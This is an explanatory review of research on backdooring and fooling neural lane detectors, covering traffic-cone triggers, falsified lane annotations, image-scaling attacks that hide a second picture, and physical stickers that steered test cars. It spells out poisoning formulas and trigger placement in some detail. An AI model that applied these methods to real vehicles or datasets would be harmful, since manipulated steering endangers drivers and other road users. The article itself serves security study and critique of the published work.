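# Backdoored lane-detection networks triggered by traffic cones and roadside objects

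## How lane detectors learn, and how a backdoor gets in

Lane detection finds the boundaries of traffic lanes in images from a vehicle's camera. Driver-assistance systems that keep a car in the middle of its lane depend on it. The most accurate lane detectors use a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, rather than from hand-written rules. Developers train the network by feeding it thousands of road images in which people have marked the lanes, and adjusting the weights until its output matches the marks. Anyone who can alter some of those images or marks can therefore influence what the network learns. A backdoor is a behaviour, planted by an attacker during training, that appears only when a chosen object or pattern, called the trigger, is in the picture. Since 2022, researchers have planted backdoors in lane detectors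 using traffic cones as triggers, and later using patches that resemble mud.

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) divides lane centring into three steps. First, the detector finds the lane lines in a camera frame. Next, a controller computes a path, typically midway between the left and right lines, and a steering angle to follow it. Finally, the car turns its wheels, within a limit on how far they may turn at each step. Because the controller takes its path mainly from the detected lines, a misplaced line can cause a steering error, but only if the mistake lasts. In the production system Sato and colleagues examined, a single wrong frame could move the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres at 45 miles per hour.

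### From a picture to a list of numbers

*Keep your Eyes on the Lane* (Tabelini, Berriel and colleagues, 2020) gives a typical specification. The input is a colour image from a front-facing camera, and the output is a set of lane boundary lines. In this literature, "lane" means the boundary line, not the strip of road that a car drives in. Each lane is described using evenly spaced horizontal rows across the image. The rows are at the same heights for every lane, so a lane can be recorded as a list of horizontal positions, one for each row, plus a start and an end, since most lanes do not cross the whole picture.

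The annotations that people make for training have much the same form. TuSimple is a public dataset released for a lane-detection contest in 2017. *Ultra Fast Structure-aware Deep Lane Detection* (Qin, Wang and Li, 2020) lists its images as 720 pixels high, with 56 rows running from 160 to 710 in steps of 10. Each image comes with one list of row heights and, for every lane, one list of horizontal positions. The value −2 means that the lane is absent from that row, and conversion code such as OpenI's *convert tusimple* drops those entries, along with any lane that has −2 throughout. In an invented example, a lane whose far end lies at row 250 would have −2 nine times, then 632, 625, 617 and so on down the image.

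During training, a loss function measures how far the network's output is from these numbers, and an optimiser changes the weights to reduce the difference. The network receives no other information about where the lanes are. If somebody changes the numbers so that a lane bends left where the road bends right, training treats the left bend as correct.

### Four kinds of detector

Sato and Chen, in *WIP*, a workshop paper of 2022, sort detectors into four families.

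Segmentation, the most literal approach, has the network decide for every pixel whether it belongs to a lane line. *Spatial As Deep* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2017) introduced SCNN, which won the TuSimple contest with this method. Lane lines are long, thin and often hidden behind other cars, so SCNN passes information across the image slice by slice, down, up, right and left, so that a visible stretch of paint can help locate a hidden one. It produces one probability map for each of four lanes, finds the strongest response every 20 rows, and joins those points with a smooth curve. *RESA* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea by repeatedly shifting slices of the network's feature map vertically and horizontally until each pixel has gathered information from the whole image.

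Anchor-based detectors start with candidate lines and correct them. LaneATT (Tabelini and colleagues) has 2,782 straight candidates that start at the left, bottom or right edge of the image at various angles, and for speed it keeps only the roughly 1,000 that most often lie near real lanes. For each candidate, it estimates the probability that a lane is there, the sideways distance between lane and candidate at each row, and the lane's length. An attention mechanism combines information from the other candidates, which helps where a car hides the paint. Because real lanes do not always begin at the edge of the image, *ADNet* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) predicts starting points anywhere in the image, each with a direction, and builds the candidates from those.

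Row-wise classification treats lane detection as a multiple-choice question for each row of the image. UltraFast, the model of Qin, Wang and Li, divides each row into cells (100 of them on TuSimple) and picks the cell that contains the lane, with one extra cell for "no lane in this row". If Prob(k) is the probability that the network assigns to cell k, the lane's position can be taken as the average Σ k · Prob(k), which may fall between cells. This method requires far fewer decisions than classifying every pixel. With common settings for the second dataset below, Qin, Wang and Li estimate that it ideally needs about 17,000 calculations, against 1.15 million for segmentation. *Ultra Fast Deep Lane Detection with Hybrid Anchor Driven Ordinal Classification* (Qin, Zhang and Li, 2022) presents a second version, which places lanes on columns as well as rows and treats the cells as an ordered scale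 instead of unrelated options.

Polynomial detectors predict a curve for each lane instead of a set of points. *PolyLaneNet* (Tabelini, Berriel and colleagues, 2020) returns the curve's coefficients, by default for x = a₀ + a₁y + a₂y² + a₃y³, where y is the height in the image and x the horizontal position. It also returns a confidence score and a vertical offset that limits the lane's extent. This takes little computation, and OpenPilot, an open-source driving system, also uses a curve-fitting detector. But PolyLaneNet's accuracy on TuSimple is 88.62% in Sato and Chen's table, where the representatives of the other three families all exceed 95%. The model is also biased towards straight lanes, which dominate its training data.

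The borders between these families are loose. Xiao and colleagues, for instance, count UltraFast among the anchor methods. Nor are the designs new, although *Real-Time Lane Detection via Efficient Feature Alignment and Covariance Optimization* (2026) still reviews LaneATT and UltraFast next to later models such as CondLaneNet and CLRNet. For an attacker the more important fact is what the families share. SCNN paints the annotated lane as a stripe 16 pixels wide and learns the stripe, UltraFast converts it into cells, and PolyLaneNet fits a curve to its points. All of them start from the same human marks, so one false annotation can reach any of them. (They do not all prove equally easy to corrupt, as later experiments found.)

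### The two datasets

Most of the research on lane-detection backdoors uses TuSimple, and some of it also uses CULane, which Pan and colleagues released with SCNN.

| | TuSimple | CULane |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated images | 6,408 | 133,235 |
| Training / validation / test | 3,268 / 358 / 2,782 | 88,880 / 9,675 / 34,680 |
| Image size in pixels | 1280 × 720 | 1640 × 590 |
| Roads | US highways, light traffic | Beijing: urban, rural and highway |
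| Lanes marked per image | up to 5 | up to 4 |

Papers often combine TuSimple's training and validation images, which gives the usual figure of 3,626 training images. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the cone trigger, uses that figure but also lists 410 validation images. Adding the 2,782 test images gives a total larger than the dataset, so the 410 is probably a mistake.

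CULane is much harder than the other dataset. Pan and colleagues took its frames from more than 55 hours of driving by six vehicles. By their count, eight difficult categories, including crowded roads, night and dazzling light, make up 72.3% of the dataset. Annotators also marked lanes that were hidden by traffic or worn away, inferring their position from the surroundings. This is sensible for a car that has to drive on such roads, but it makes tampering harder to detect, because a lane annotated where no paint is visible may be legitimate.

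Dataset size also matters. The poisoning rate is the share of training images that an attacker has altered, so a rate of 1% means about 36 images in TuSimple and almost 900 in CULane.

### Fooling a finished detector

Before anyone tried to corrupt a lane detector during training, two groups had shown how to deceive one that was already trained. They used adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker designs, usually by automated search, to make an otherwise sound network produce wrong outputs. Both papers appeared at a security conference in 2021.

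In *Too Good to Be Safe*, Jing, Tang and colleagues reverse-engineered the software of a Tesla Model S far enough to read the camera image entering the lane detector and the lane image leaving it, without needing to know how the network in between worked. A search algorithm then varied the length, width, position and brightness of a small marking to find one that was faint to the eye yet produced a strong false lane. They tested this physically with white stickers one centimetre wide. At a crossroads, where the real lines stop, the car in auto-steer mode followed the false lane and ended up 5.1 metres to the side, in the oncoming lane. Tesla confirmed the effect and replied that drivers must pay full attention while the mode is on.

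Sato and colleagues attacked the more ordinary case, a road with intact lane lines, using a patch that looks like a dirty road repair. They computed its grey pattern with full knowledge of OpenPilot's network and kept it darker than the real lines. Across 80 simulated scenarios built from recorded drives, the attack succeeded at least 97.5% of the time. It took at most 0.903 seconds on average, while a typical driver takes 2.5 seconds to react. Success on a highway meant a sideways drift of 0.735 metres, enough to touch the lane line. In the simulations, software redrew each camera frame to match the car's changed course. In a real car, they injected the attack's recorded effect into the system, and the car hit dummy obstacles in all ten trials.

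Sato and Chen tested whether this carried over to other detectors by running one model from each family on 20 recorded highway drives, with an attack to the left and one to the right on each. A line drawn on the road pushed the car the intended way in 90% of runs with LaneATT, 83% with UltraFast, 58% with SCNN and 30% with PolyLaneNet. The optimised patch did so in 75% to 78% of runs with the first three models and 48% with PolyLaneNet. These figures need some caution, because the first three models also strayed from the human driver's course in 20% to 30% of drives with no attack, and PolyLaneNet in 5%. Still, by early 2022 it was clear that lane detectors of every common type could be fooled from the roadside.

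### Corrupting a detector in training

An adversarial example exploits errors that the network already makes, without changing the network. The attacker needs no access to training, but has to find a pattern that works and, in the patch attack, fit it to a particular stretch of road. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the pattern first and then has the network learn to make errors when it appears. Han and colleagues define the aim using a detector M, a clean image s, and an image sᵗ that contains the trigger t. M(s) should give the true lanes, and M(sᵗ) should give wrong ones.

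A few poisoned images can be enough because training minimises the average error over the whole set. The clean images, by far the majority, teach the network to detect lanes correctly. In the poisoned images, the trigger is the only feature that regularly appears with the false annotation, so the network can fit both groups by making its output depend on the trigger. A developer who then tests the network on ordinary road images will see normal accuracy.

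Han and colleagues argue that adversarial attacks are impractical on real roads because some require access to the car's image processing while it drives, the physical ones look odd enough to notice, and a pattern that works on one road may fail on the next. The last point is fair, but the second is weaker because existing attacks include one-centimetre stickers and a patch whose designers tested its stealthiness in a user study. The backdoor is also demanding, since someone needs access to the training data.

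In Han and colleagues' threat model, the attacker is a dishonest data vendor or annotation service. Developers of self-driving cars commonly pay outside firms to annotate their images, and such a firm could add a small proportion of poisoned ones. It does not control the training or know which kind of detector the customer will train. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, has highlighted the danger of backdoors in autonomous driving. Han and colleagues support their premise with a market analysis of outsourced annotation, though they cite no case of a firm doing this. They also treat vendors and annotation services alike, which seems too simple. A vendor supplies both images and annotations and can tamper with both. A service that only annotates the customer's own images could falsify a lane, but it would need the trigger to be in the image already, or some way to swap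 the image.

Backdoors in image classifiers were well established by then, but lane detection was a harder target. To poison a classifier of traffic signs, an attacker can paste a small pattern onto some stop signs and relabel them as speed limits. The same false label, taken from a fixed list, works for every poisoned image. A lane detector outputs a set of curves instead of a class, so the attacker has to draw a false curve for each image, with a shape and position that could pass for a lane on that particular road. Sato and colleagues had faced the same problem with their patch. Earlier attacks lowered the probability of the correct class, so the team had to devise a new objective for bending the detected lane.

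An attacker who does not know which network the customer will train cannot target classes internal to a particular network, such as UltraFast's cells or SCNN's pixel classes. The poison therefore has to be in the images and annotated points, which every family of lane detectors uses. The attacker also needs a suitable trigger. Most earlier work with physical triggers targeted face recognition, but a trigger for roads must look natural there and rarely occur by chance in the chosen form. Han and colleagues chose two traffic cones, one upright and one lying on its side.

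## 2022: two traffic cones and false lane annotations

Han and colleagues say they built their trigger from traffic cones because cones are so common on roads that neither a passenger nor a developer looking through training images would find one suspicious. The attacker needs to arrange the cones in an uncommon way. If the backdoor reacted to any cone, the detector would misread the lanes at the first roadworks it passed, and its developer would look for the fault.

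### The choice of trigger

The trigger must look natural on a road but rarely appear there by chance. These demands conflict, because the more ordinary an object is, the more often a car will meet it. Han and colleagues compromise by using two traffic cones with a fixed shape and position. The cones are close together, one upright and one fallen over, in the lane next to the car's own, near the boundary line. They write that the backdoor activates only when both the shape and the position match. An attacker could also choose more cones, or other poses and places.

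Most earlier backdoors used a block of altered pixels as the trigger, so the attacker had to edit the input image. On a road, that would require access to the camera's output while the car is driving, whereas anyone can put down two cones. The backdoor activates when the approaching car is at a certain distance, presumably because the cones have to appear about as large as they did in training.

The evidence that the arrangement is rare is weak. Han and colleagues report finding no examples of it in normal road conditions in common traffic datasets, but they do not say how many images they inspected. In an earlier draft of the paper, *Clean-Annotation Backdoor Attack against Lane Detection Systems in the Wild*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2022) name TuSimple as one of the datasets. Its quiet highways probably have few cones of any kind. If they inspected all 6,408 annotated TuSimple images and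 found no match, they could conclude with 95% confidence that the arrangement occurs in fewer than about one in 2,100 images on similar roads. A camera taking 20 frames a second records 2,100 images in under two minutes, although neighbouring frames mostly show the same scene.

The claim that both conditions must hold is also untested. Han and colleagues report no trial with a single upright cone, with two upright cones, or with the right pair in the wrong place. Their method does little to train the network to require both conditions, because every poisoned image contains the complete arrangement and the attacker adds no correctly annotated images of cones in other arrangements. A network could fit such data by reacting to a fallen cone alone, or perhaps to any cone-coloured object near the line. That would make accidental activation more likely, especially on city roads.

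In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) dispute that the cones look natural. They object that a trigger at a fixed location is visually salient and easy for people to recognise. This seems right for somebody looking through the poisoned training images, where the same pair appears repeatedly beside the line, but it is less convincing for a driver, who passes the cones once. Han and colleagues did not ask test subjects whether the cones look natural, although Sato and colleagues had done so for their dirty-road patch.

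### Making a poisoned image

The poison-annotation attack is the simpler of the two methods in the 2022 paper. The attacker randomly selects between 20 and 100 training images, depending on the trial, then picks a lane boundary in each one and inserts two cones beside it. The cones are visible in the altered image, and its lane annotation is wrong.

The cones have to fit the scene, so the attacker adjusts their size and relative distance to the camera that took the picture. An object's height in pixels equals the camera's focal length in pixels times the object's real height, divided by its distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 70-centimetre cone would be 70 pixels high at ten metres and 35 at twenty.

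Next, the attacker replaces the numbers for the chosen boundary with those of a false curve and leaves the other boundaries alone. In the example Han and colleagues print, the false line heads left, so a car following it would cross the real boundary into the left lane. The altered images then replace the originals in the training set. The set still has 3,626 images, so counting them would not reveal the attack, and the network never sees the same scenes with their correct annotations.

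Han and colleagues write GT(s), for "ground truth", for the correct list of boundaries in an image s, which is [l₁, l₂, …, lₙ]. If the attacker chooses boundary number k and a region p along it, the poisoned image and its annotation are

sᵗ = s + Trigger(lₖ, p)

GT(sᵗ) = GT(s) ⊙ (1 − signₖ) + f(lₖ, p) × signₖ

In the first line, the attacker adds the cones to the image at the chosen place. In the second line, signₖ is a list of n numbers with a 1 in position k and 0s elsewhere, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists item by item. The first term therefore keeps every boundary except boundary k, and the second term replaces that boundary with the false curve, f(lₖ, p).

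In this invented example, an image has three boundaries. The annotation is shortened to three rows, from row 700 near the car to row 300 far away, and each number in it is a boundary's horizontal position in pixels.

| Boundary | Row 700 | Row 500 | Row 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| l₁, left edge of the neighbouring lane | 40 | 305 | 575 |
| l₂, left edge of the car's lane | 400 | 505 | 615 |
| l₃, right edge of the car's lane | 880 | 775 | 665 |
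| f(l₂, p), the false version of l₂ | 400 | 440 | 430 |

The attacker picks l₂, so sign₂ is [0, 1, 0] and 1 − sign₂ is [1, 0, 1]. The first term of the formula gives [l₁, 0, l₃], the second gives [0, f(l₂, p), 0], and their sum is [l₁, f(l₂, p), l₃]. Only the second boundary is false, but at row 300 it moves the midpoint that the controller steers for from 640 to about 548, which turns the path left.

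In the formula, f stands for whatever false curve the attacker draws. Han and colleagues give no rule for the curve's shape, although this is the most delicate part. The draft's one relevant observation is that the detected boundary diverges from the true one right in front of the vehicle, not just beyond the cones.

The poisoned images differ from clean ones only in the cones. When LaneATT, the anchor-based model, trains on a poisoned image, its loss function rewards candidate lines near the false curve and penalises those near the real line, even though that line is still visible.

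The attack's weakness is that a person can see the mistake by opening one of these images with its annotation drawn on top. Han and colleagues write that the attack works only where the developer cannot inspect the training data by hand, for instance because there is too much of it. A few people could check TuSimple's 3,626 images, but CULane's 88,880 training images might well be too many.

### What happened to LaneATT

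Han and colleagues trained four detectors, one from each family, on versions of TuSimple with 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 poisoned images, using each model's default settings. They tested every trained model on 50 clean images and on the same 50 with the cones added. They scored each model by rotation angle, the angle in the image between the true and predicted directions of travel, so a good detector should score close to zero.

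The table gives the averages for LaneATT. Its last column comes from the draft and shows the share of predicted lane points that were close enough to the true ones. The models in the draft and the final paper are probably the same, because nearly all of their accuracies on clean images match to two decimal places.

| Poisoned images | Share of training set | Angle, clean images | Angle, images with cones | Points correct, images with cones |
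|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6° | 0.9° | 95.38% |
| 20 | 0.55% | 0.6° | 24.6° | 76.49% |
| 40 | 1.10% | 0.7° | 25.9° | 76.19% |
| 60 | 1.65% | 0.6° | 26.1° | 76.04% |
| 80 | 2.21% | 0.6° | 26.3° | 76.03% |
| 100 | 2.76% | 0.6° | 25.4° | 75.79% |

The unpoisoned model in the first row is a control for the effect of the cones themselves, which might confuse any lane detector, for example by hiding part of the line. The cones moved the unpoisoned LaneATT's output by only 0.3 degrees. After the model was trained with 20 poisoned images, the same cones produced an error of 24.6 degrees, so almost all of that error comes from the poison.

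On clean images, LaneATT's average angle stayed at 0.6 or 0.7 degrees and its accuracy stayed between 94.9% and 95.6%, so the poison had not simply made it a worse detector.

It is not certain that the cones themselves triggered the error. The test images had cones inserted in the same way as the training images, so LaneATT could have reacted to traces of the editing instead. Vehicle tests with two real cones, presented on the project page of Han, Xu and colleagues, make this less likely, though the poison-annotation trials on the road used SCNN. A further control would have been to show the poisoned model a different object in the same place.

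For all four unpoisoned detectors, the draft's table lists the same accuracy with cones as without them, to two decimals (95.38% in both cases for this model). The angles changed slightly when the cones appeared, so it would be surprising if the accuracies had not. The accuracies with cones may have been copied from the clean column instead of measured. This does not affect the angle control.

### Why more poison added little

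Increasing the number of poisoned images from 20 to 100 raised LaneATT's rotation angle by only 0.8 degrees, and the angle was highest at 80 images. UltraFast's angle rose from 15.8 to 20.8 degrees. Han and colleagues conclude that a larger poisoning ratio leads to a larger rotation, but this does not describe LaneATT very well.

The likely reason is that the attacker's annotations limit the score. The false curves turn away from the true road by some average angle, and a network that reproduced them perfectly would score about that angle. Extra poisoned images can make the link between the cones and the false curve more reliable, but they do not make the curve bend further. Training also runs through the whole set many times, so the network trains on each of the 20 images repeatedly. LaneATT had apparently learned most of the link from those 20.

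It is hard to say how close the attack came to the ceiling, because Han and colleagues do not report the angle of the false annotations. Each score is also an average over 50 images, so 25 degrees could mean that the detected lanes turned by about that much in every image, or that they turned by more in most images and not at all in a few. On the one image for which the paper gives an individual value, LaneATT was off by 35 degrees, well above its average. The paper gives one average per setting, with no measure of spread and no repeated training runs, so the differences between 24.6 and 26.3 degrees may be due to chance.

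Testing fewer than 20 poisoned images would have been more informative, because LaneATT changes from ignoring the cones to following the false lane somewhere between 0 and 20, and the experiment has no measurements in that range. Even 20 images is very few by the standards of this literature. Liao and colleagues give 10% as an example of the small share an attacker needs to poison, which in TuSimple would be more than 360 images.

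The flat curve helps an attacker, because every additional poisoned image increases the risk of discovery. If a developer checked 100 randomly chosen training images, the chance of finding at least one of 20 poisoned ones would be about 43%. With 100 poisoned images, the chance would be about 94%, and the extra 80 would have gained the attacker less than one degree.

The test conditions were nevertheless favourable, because the 50 triggered images came from the same dataset as the training images and the cones had their prescribed shape and position. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024) criticises existing attacks for neglecting changes in viewpoint, weather and light, which a moving car will encounter.

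### The claim of 96% success

In their introduction, Han and colleagues claim a success rate of about 96% with less than 3% of the data poisoned. The poisoning figure matches the experiment, since 100 images are 2.76% of the training set. The 96% figure has no clear source, because the main results are angles and Han and colleagues do not define how many degrees count as a success.

In the appendix, Han and colleagues do calculate an attack success rate, which they describe as "very low" for every model, whereas the introduction gives a success rate of 96%. They say these low rates do not fit the test results they inspected, and conclude that the measure is unsuitable.

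The draft offers a probable explanation. It contains the same sentence about 96%, but there the success rate was one of the two main measures. The authors first calculated an accuracy for each boundary, the share of its predicted points that lay within a set distance of the true ones. They then compared this accuracy with and without the cones. An image counted as a success if the worst-affected boundary lost at least a chosen fraction of its accuracy, which they called ε₂. By this measure, LaneATT and UltraFast came close to 100% at various thresholds, while SCNN did less well. A figure of 96% would fit among these results, although the draft does not connect it with a particular model, threshold or number of poisoned images. (With 50 test images, it would mean 48 successes.)

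The final version uses the rotation angle as its main measure and moves the success rate to the appendix. It also changes the success rate formula, which no longer singles out the worst-affected boundary. As printed, the formula is ambiguous because it compares a list of losses with a single threshold. The paper attributes the low scores to the fact that the attack affects only the lane the car is driving in, while the calculation includes all the boundaries.

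Suppose that in the invented image with three boundaries, the detector gets 95% of the points right on each boundary without the cones. With the cones, it still gets 95% right on l₁ and l₃ but only 19% on l₂, a relative loss of 80%. If the threshold is a 50% loss, the draft's rule counts this image as a success because its worst boundary lost 80%. The average loss over the three boundaries is only 27%, which is below the threshold. A rule based on the average would therefore count the image as a failure, as would a rule that required every boundary to lose half its accuracy, even though the car would turn left regardless of the rule.

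LaneATT's measured accuracy follows the same pattern. In the draft, with 20 poisoned images, it was 95.49% on clean images and 76.49% on images with cones, a relative fall of 20%. A detector that lost one of five boundaries entirely and kept the other four would show about the same fall, and TuSimple images have up to five. With an averaged measure, any threshold well above 20% would therefore give a low success rate however well the attack worked. Han and colleagues compared the two calculations in the draft and rejected the averaged one as misleading. The final paper's appendix presents its low scores under the caption the draft used for the averaged ones, so they may be the same results.

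If this reconstruction is right, the two statements are consistent, but the 96% is weaker evidence than it seems. It would be the share of images in which the detector got at least one boundary badly wrong. The rule compares the output only with the true lane, so a boundary that bent right when the attacker wanted left would also count. The published paper also no longer contains the measure that probably produced the number. The jump in LaneATT's angle from 0.9 to 24.6 degrees is much stronger evidence that the backdoor works, and it does not depend on a choice of threshold.

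Neither number measures what a car would do. Han (2024) wrote in his doctoral thesis, *Security Investigation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, that earlier backdoor work on lane detection lacked end-to-end evaluation, which follows an error through the complete driving system. The test platform he describes keeps traffic cones as one of its four triggers and also measures how often vehicles collide or leave their lane.

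## 2022: poisoned images whose annotations look correct

Han and colleagues designed a second method, the clean-annotation attack, in case the customer inspects the training images. The poisoned image shows an ordinary road without cones, and its annotation follows the lanes in the picture. The image changes only when the customer's software shrinks it for training. The network then receives a picture of a different road, with cones on it, paired with the original road's annotation.

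### Why clean-label methods did not carry over

Researchers had already attacked image classifiers without using false labels. In these clean-label attacks, the attacker keeps the correct label but adds a pattern to the image, invisible to people, that changes the class a network predicts. For example, a photograph of a speed-limit sign, still labeled "speed limit", might produce nearly the same response inside the network as a stop sign, so training would associate that response with the wrong sign.

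Han and colleagues rule these methods out because lane detectors do not predict classes. Some detectors do predict classes internally, but an attacker would still have to compute the invisible pattern using a particular network, or one like it, without knowing which kind the customer will train.

The attack therefore had to exploit a step before an image reaches the network. Resizing is an obvious candidate, because most networks accept only one image size. TuSimple's images measure 1280 × 720 pixels, and all four detectors that Han and colleagues attacked shrink them first.

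### Hiding one picture inside another

*Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017), an early account of the attack, describes the weakness using the simplest way to shrink an image, which is to copy the nearest pixel and ignore the rest. Shrinking an image from 4 × 4 pixels to 2 × 2 this way uses only a quarter of the original pixels, so an attacker can fill the other three quarters with anything without changing the result. The lane attack builds on two later papers. *Seeing is Not Believing*, by Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), a different group from the one behind ADNet, automated the construction of such images. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, by Quiring and Rieck (2020), then used them against image classifiers.

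Most software uses something better than copying the nearest pixel. Bilinear scaling takes a weighted average of the four pixels around the point it samples. Suppose that an image shrinks by a factor of four in each direction, so that every block of 4 × 4 pixels becomes one pixel. Without smoothing, bilinear scaling reads only the four pixels in the middle of the block. Here is an invented block that had a brightness of 200 throughout (0 is black and 255 is white) until an attacker changed those four pixels to 40:

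```
200  200  200  200
200   40   40  200
200   40   40  200
200  200  200  200
```

The block's mean brightness is now (12 × 200 + 4 × 40) / 16 = 160, so a person looking from a normal distance sees a somewhat darker patch, but the scaled pixel has dropped from 200 to 40. By setting the middle pixels of every block this way, the attacker can make the small image show whatever they like.

Two numbers largely determine how well this works, according to Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*. One is the reduction β, the original size divided by the new size. The other is the kernel width σ, the width in pixels of the window that the scaling function reads around each sampling point. If the window is narrower than the step from one sampling point to the next, there are gaps between the windows, and the pixels in the gaps have no effect on the result. The share of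 pixels that the function reads is at most

r = (σₕ × σᵥ) / (βₕ × βᵥ)

where h and v stand for the horizontal and vertical directions. In the invented block, σ is 2 and β is 4 in both directions, so r is 4/16, or a quarter. When r is small, an attacker can control the small image while leaving most of the large one alone.

The calculation is also easy to automate. Common image libraries shrink an image in one direction and then the other, and each step is a weighted sum with fixed weights. The whole operation therefore uses no neural network and can be written as a matrix multiplication, scale(A) = L · A · R, where L and R depend only on the scaling function and the image's sizes before and after scaling.

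### One sample, followed through

Han and colleagues could not copy the attack on classifiers directly, because there a target class tells the attacker what the hidden picture should show. They decided that the hidden road should turn the opposite way from the visible one, to send the car as far off course as possible. For each poisoned sample, they combine two images from the training set:

| Symbol | What the image shows | Annotation |
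|---|---|---|
| s₀ | a road turning right | right turn |
| s₁ | a road turning left | left turn (not used) |
| s₁ᵗ | the same left turn, with two cones added | none needed |
| s₀* | to the eye, the right turn of s₀, without cones | right turn |
| scale(s₀*) | the left turn with cones | right turn |

The attacker delivers s₀* with s₀'s annotation, and an inspector who opens the file sees a right turn marked as a right turn. The training software then shrinks the image to scale(s₀*) and divides the annotated positions by the same factor, which leaves the shape of the annotated lane unchanged.

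An annotation might place a lane boundary at positions 400, 520 and 700 as it runs away from the car, bending right. When the image is shrunk by a factor of two, the annotated positions become 200, 260 and 350. But the paint in the shrunken image comes from the other road and might lie at 200, 225 and 210. Predicting 350 for the line at 210 then lowers the network's loss, and the cones distinguish this image from the normal left turns in the training set. Real cones on the road activate the backdoor because ordinary scaling leaves them in the picture.

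The poison-annotation attack falsifies one chosen boundary, while this method gives the network the lanes of a different road. All the boundaries are wrong, but they are realistic because a person drew them for a real photograph, so the attacker doesn't have to invent a false curve.

To find s₀*, Han and colleagues minimise the sum of two distances:

‖s₀* − s₀‖₂ + ‖scale(s₀*) − s₁ᵗ‖₂

The symbol ‖ ‖₂ means squaring the difference at every pixel, adding up the squares and taking the square root. The term ‖s₀* − s₀‖₂ measures how much the poisoned image differs from the clean right turn, so making it small hides the change. The term ‖scale(s₀*) − s₁ᵗ‖₂ measures how much the shrunken image differs from the left turn with cones, so making it small preserves the poison when the image is shrunk.

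As printed, the formula gives its smallest sum for the invented block when the attacker changes nothing. Changing four pixels by 160 each adds √(4 × 160²) = 320 to the hiding term but removes only 160 from the poison term. Xiao and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring a match. They look for the smallest change to the source image that brings every scaled pixel within a set tolerance of the target (1% of the maximum brightness in their experiments). Han and colleagues presumably did something similar or gave their two terms different weights, but they do not say.

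### What LaneATT learned

Han and colleagues ran the attack in both directions. L2R makes the detector read a left turn as a right turn, and R2L does the reverse. For each attack, they picked 100 left-turn and 100 right-turn images by hand from TuSimple's training set and replaced originals with poisoned versions. They probably paired the two groups to produce 100 poisoned images, or 2.76% of the training set. If they altered all 200, the share would be 5.5%. They then tested each model as before, with and without cones.

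| LaneATT | L2R, unpoisoned | L2R, poisoned | R2L, unpoisoned | R2L, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle, clean images | 0.6° | 0.7° | 0.7° | 0.7° |
| Angle, images with cones | 0.9° | 21.3° | 0.8° | 22.4° |
| Points correct, clean images | 94.53% | 94.16% | 94.90% | 94.92% |

With the cones in view, an unpoisoned LaneATT was off by 0.9 degrees or less and a poisoned one by more than 21, so the backdoor clearly worked. The L2R poison consists entirely of left turns with right-turn annotations, which could have made the network worse at left turns even without cones. Its average error on images without cones rose by only 0.1 degrees, which suggests this didn't happen, assuming that the test roads turned left, as the attack's definition implies.

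These angles are a little lower than the 25.4 degrees that LaneATT reached with 100 images in the poison-annotation attack, but the comparison means little. The unpoisoned models' accuracies on clean images do not match, so the test images must differ, and the false lanes come from real highway bends instead of curves drawn for the attack. Han and colleagues checked all the test images and confirmed the effect on "most" of them. They give no count, but the word suggests that the backdoor failed on some.

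The experiment shows that a network trained on these samples acquires the backdoor. But the network only receives the shrunken images, so it would have learned the backdoor just as well if the full-size versions had been obvious fakes. The table therefore provides no evidence about whether an inspector would miss the poisoned images, which is the attack's distinctive claim.

### What the attacker has to guess

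The attacker must prepare each image for a particular scaling function. Han and colleagues argue that this is a small obstacle because few functions are in common use. Of the 21 open-source detectors they examined from the TuSimple challenge, 10 use the bilinear function of Pillow, a Python image library, and seven use OpenCV's bicubic function. Two use OpenCV's bilinear function, one uses Pillow's bicubic function, and the last, ENet-SAD, treats height and width differently. An attacker could add samples made for every common function to the training set, and at least some would match the function the detector uses. Han and colleagues write that the rest would not harm the attack or the model's accuracy.

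This answer leaves out the size of the shrunken image, which Quiring and colleagues say an attacker must also know because it determines which pixels the function reads. The four detectors in the experiment use four different sizes, so covering four functions at every size would take 16 sets of samples. At 20 images per set, the smallest number that worked on LaneATT in the poison-annotation trials, that makes 320 images, or 8.8% of TuSimple's training set. Han and colleagues do not report testing such a mixture. The attack is independent of the detector's internal design, as they claim, but it depends on the detector's input size.

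Attackers who target a finished system can discover these settings by experiment. Xiao and colleagues estimated that 150 test images were enough to cover 100 possible sizes and six scaling functions, and they worked out the settings of image-recognition services run by Microsoft, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent. An attacker who poisons a training set cannot do this, because the customer has not trained the detector yet. Published code would be a good guide if the customer used a published detector unchanged, but a company that had designed its own could have picked any size. The attacker would also need to know about any cropping or rotation done before the images are shrunk, because it would shift the pixels the attacker had prepared.

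A firm that only annotates the customer's own photographs runs a further risk, because the customer could compare the altered files with the originals.

Finally, the attack requires that nobody look at the shrunken images. Han and colleagues concede that anyone who looked would see the wrong annotations, but they consider this unlikely because shrinking and training usually run as one program. They say it is more practical for the annotation service to inspect the raw data. In their threat model, however, the annotation service may be the attacker. The customer runs the training program and could easily save a few hundred of the shrunken images with their annotations.

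### How much can a small reduction hide?

Xiao and colleagues warn that the attack may fail when the original and the shrunken image are close in size, because scaling then discards too little. They also mention self-driving models that take images of 200 × 66 pixels, while the cameras recommended for them produce up to 1928 × 1208. That is a reduction of more than nine in width and 18 in height. Lane lines are thin, and the detectors in the 2022 experiment keep far more of the picture:

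| Detector | Input size | Reduction (width × height) | Scaling function | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 512 × 288 | 2.5 × 2.5 | OpenCV bicubic | 2.56 |
| LaneATT | 640 × 360 | 2 × 2 | OpenCV bicubic | 4 |
| UltraFast | 800 × 288 | 1.6 × 2.5 | Pillow bilinear | 4 |
| PolyLaneNet | 320 × 180 | 4 × 4 | OpenCV bicubic | 1 |

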